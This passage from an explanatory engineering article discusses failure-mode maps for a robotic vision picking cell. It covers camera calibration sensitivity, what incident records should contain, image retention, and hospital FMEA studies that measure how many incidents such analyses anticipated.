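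Small changes to the camera can also matter. *Sequential Planning via Anchored Robotic Keypoints* (2026) added errors to a robot's perception and ran 300 trials per condition. Mild errors in depth or camera position had no clear effect on the normal success rate of 76.7%, but larger perception errors lowered it by 25 to 48 percentage points. That robot needed calibration accurate to within about 1 cm. The bracket fixture tolerates less error, so the map should be rechecked after even a slight camera movement.

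Changes outside the vision system can also make the map out of date. If a programmer makes the PLC retry more often, or the plant moves the inspection at the assembly station, the signals and delays on the map may be wrong.

### What an incident record must keep

When someone finds a wrong bracket, the record should contain:

- the image and depth data the model received
- the complete output, including scores and rejected candidates
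- the model version, the threshold and the other settings
- the signals that the PLC and SCADA showed during the pick
- the time of the pick, the time someone found the error, and who or what found it

An engineer can use the image and the model version to repeat the calculation and check whether a new version still makes the mistake. This works only if the plant also keeps the old model file. The difference between the two times is the actual delay, which can replace the estimate on the map.

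The plant needs to keep images for longer than the longest delay before an error is discovered. The cell produces about 75 GB a day, so 30 days take about 2.3 TB, which is affordable. If customers find thin brackets after three months, the plant will have no images to check unless it has kept smaller versions, such as a cropped picture of each chosen bracket.

Records are most useful when someone compares them with the map. *Improving the safety of radiotherapy treatment processes via incident‐driven FMEA feedback loops* describes a hospital system that linked incident reports to an existing FMEA. In just over 15 months, the reports revealed 16 failure modes that the analysts had overlooked.

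### The case against the map

Critics can reasonably object that a map takes many hours to write and may then sit unread. It could even do harm if a manager treats a full table as proof that the team has found every failure.

The evidence on how well hazard analyses predict failures comes from hospitals, and it partly supports this objection. *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* compared FMEA teams' findings with 22 reported incidents involving two antibiotics. The teams had identified the type of failure in 13 of them, or 59%. Their probability scores had little relation to how often staff reported each failure. *Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment* found that a British radiotherapy centre had not anticipated 13 of 38 incidents in its FMEA.

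Seven of the nine antibiotic incidents that the teams missed were omitted doses. The guide word "no" leads directly to this failure, so a more systematic method might have found it. But both samples are small and incident reports are incomplete, so the comparison of frequencies is uncertain. No similar study of robot cells appears to exist.

These results give a plant good reason to distrust the occurrence ratings and expect gaps, but less reason to abandon the map, because the teams foresaw most of the failures and a plant without a list would have nothing to compare its incidents with. A plant can test its own map by recording, for each incident, whether the map already had a row for the failure. If it did for 24 of 40 incidents, the map covered 60% of them, and the team can use the other 16 to decide where to look next.

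Each row should also list the date of its last test and the model version tested, or the word "untested". A manager can then see that a row tested with version 3 is only a guess for version 4.
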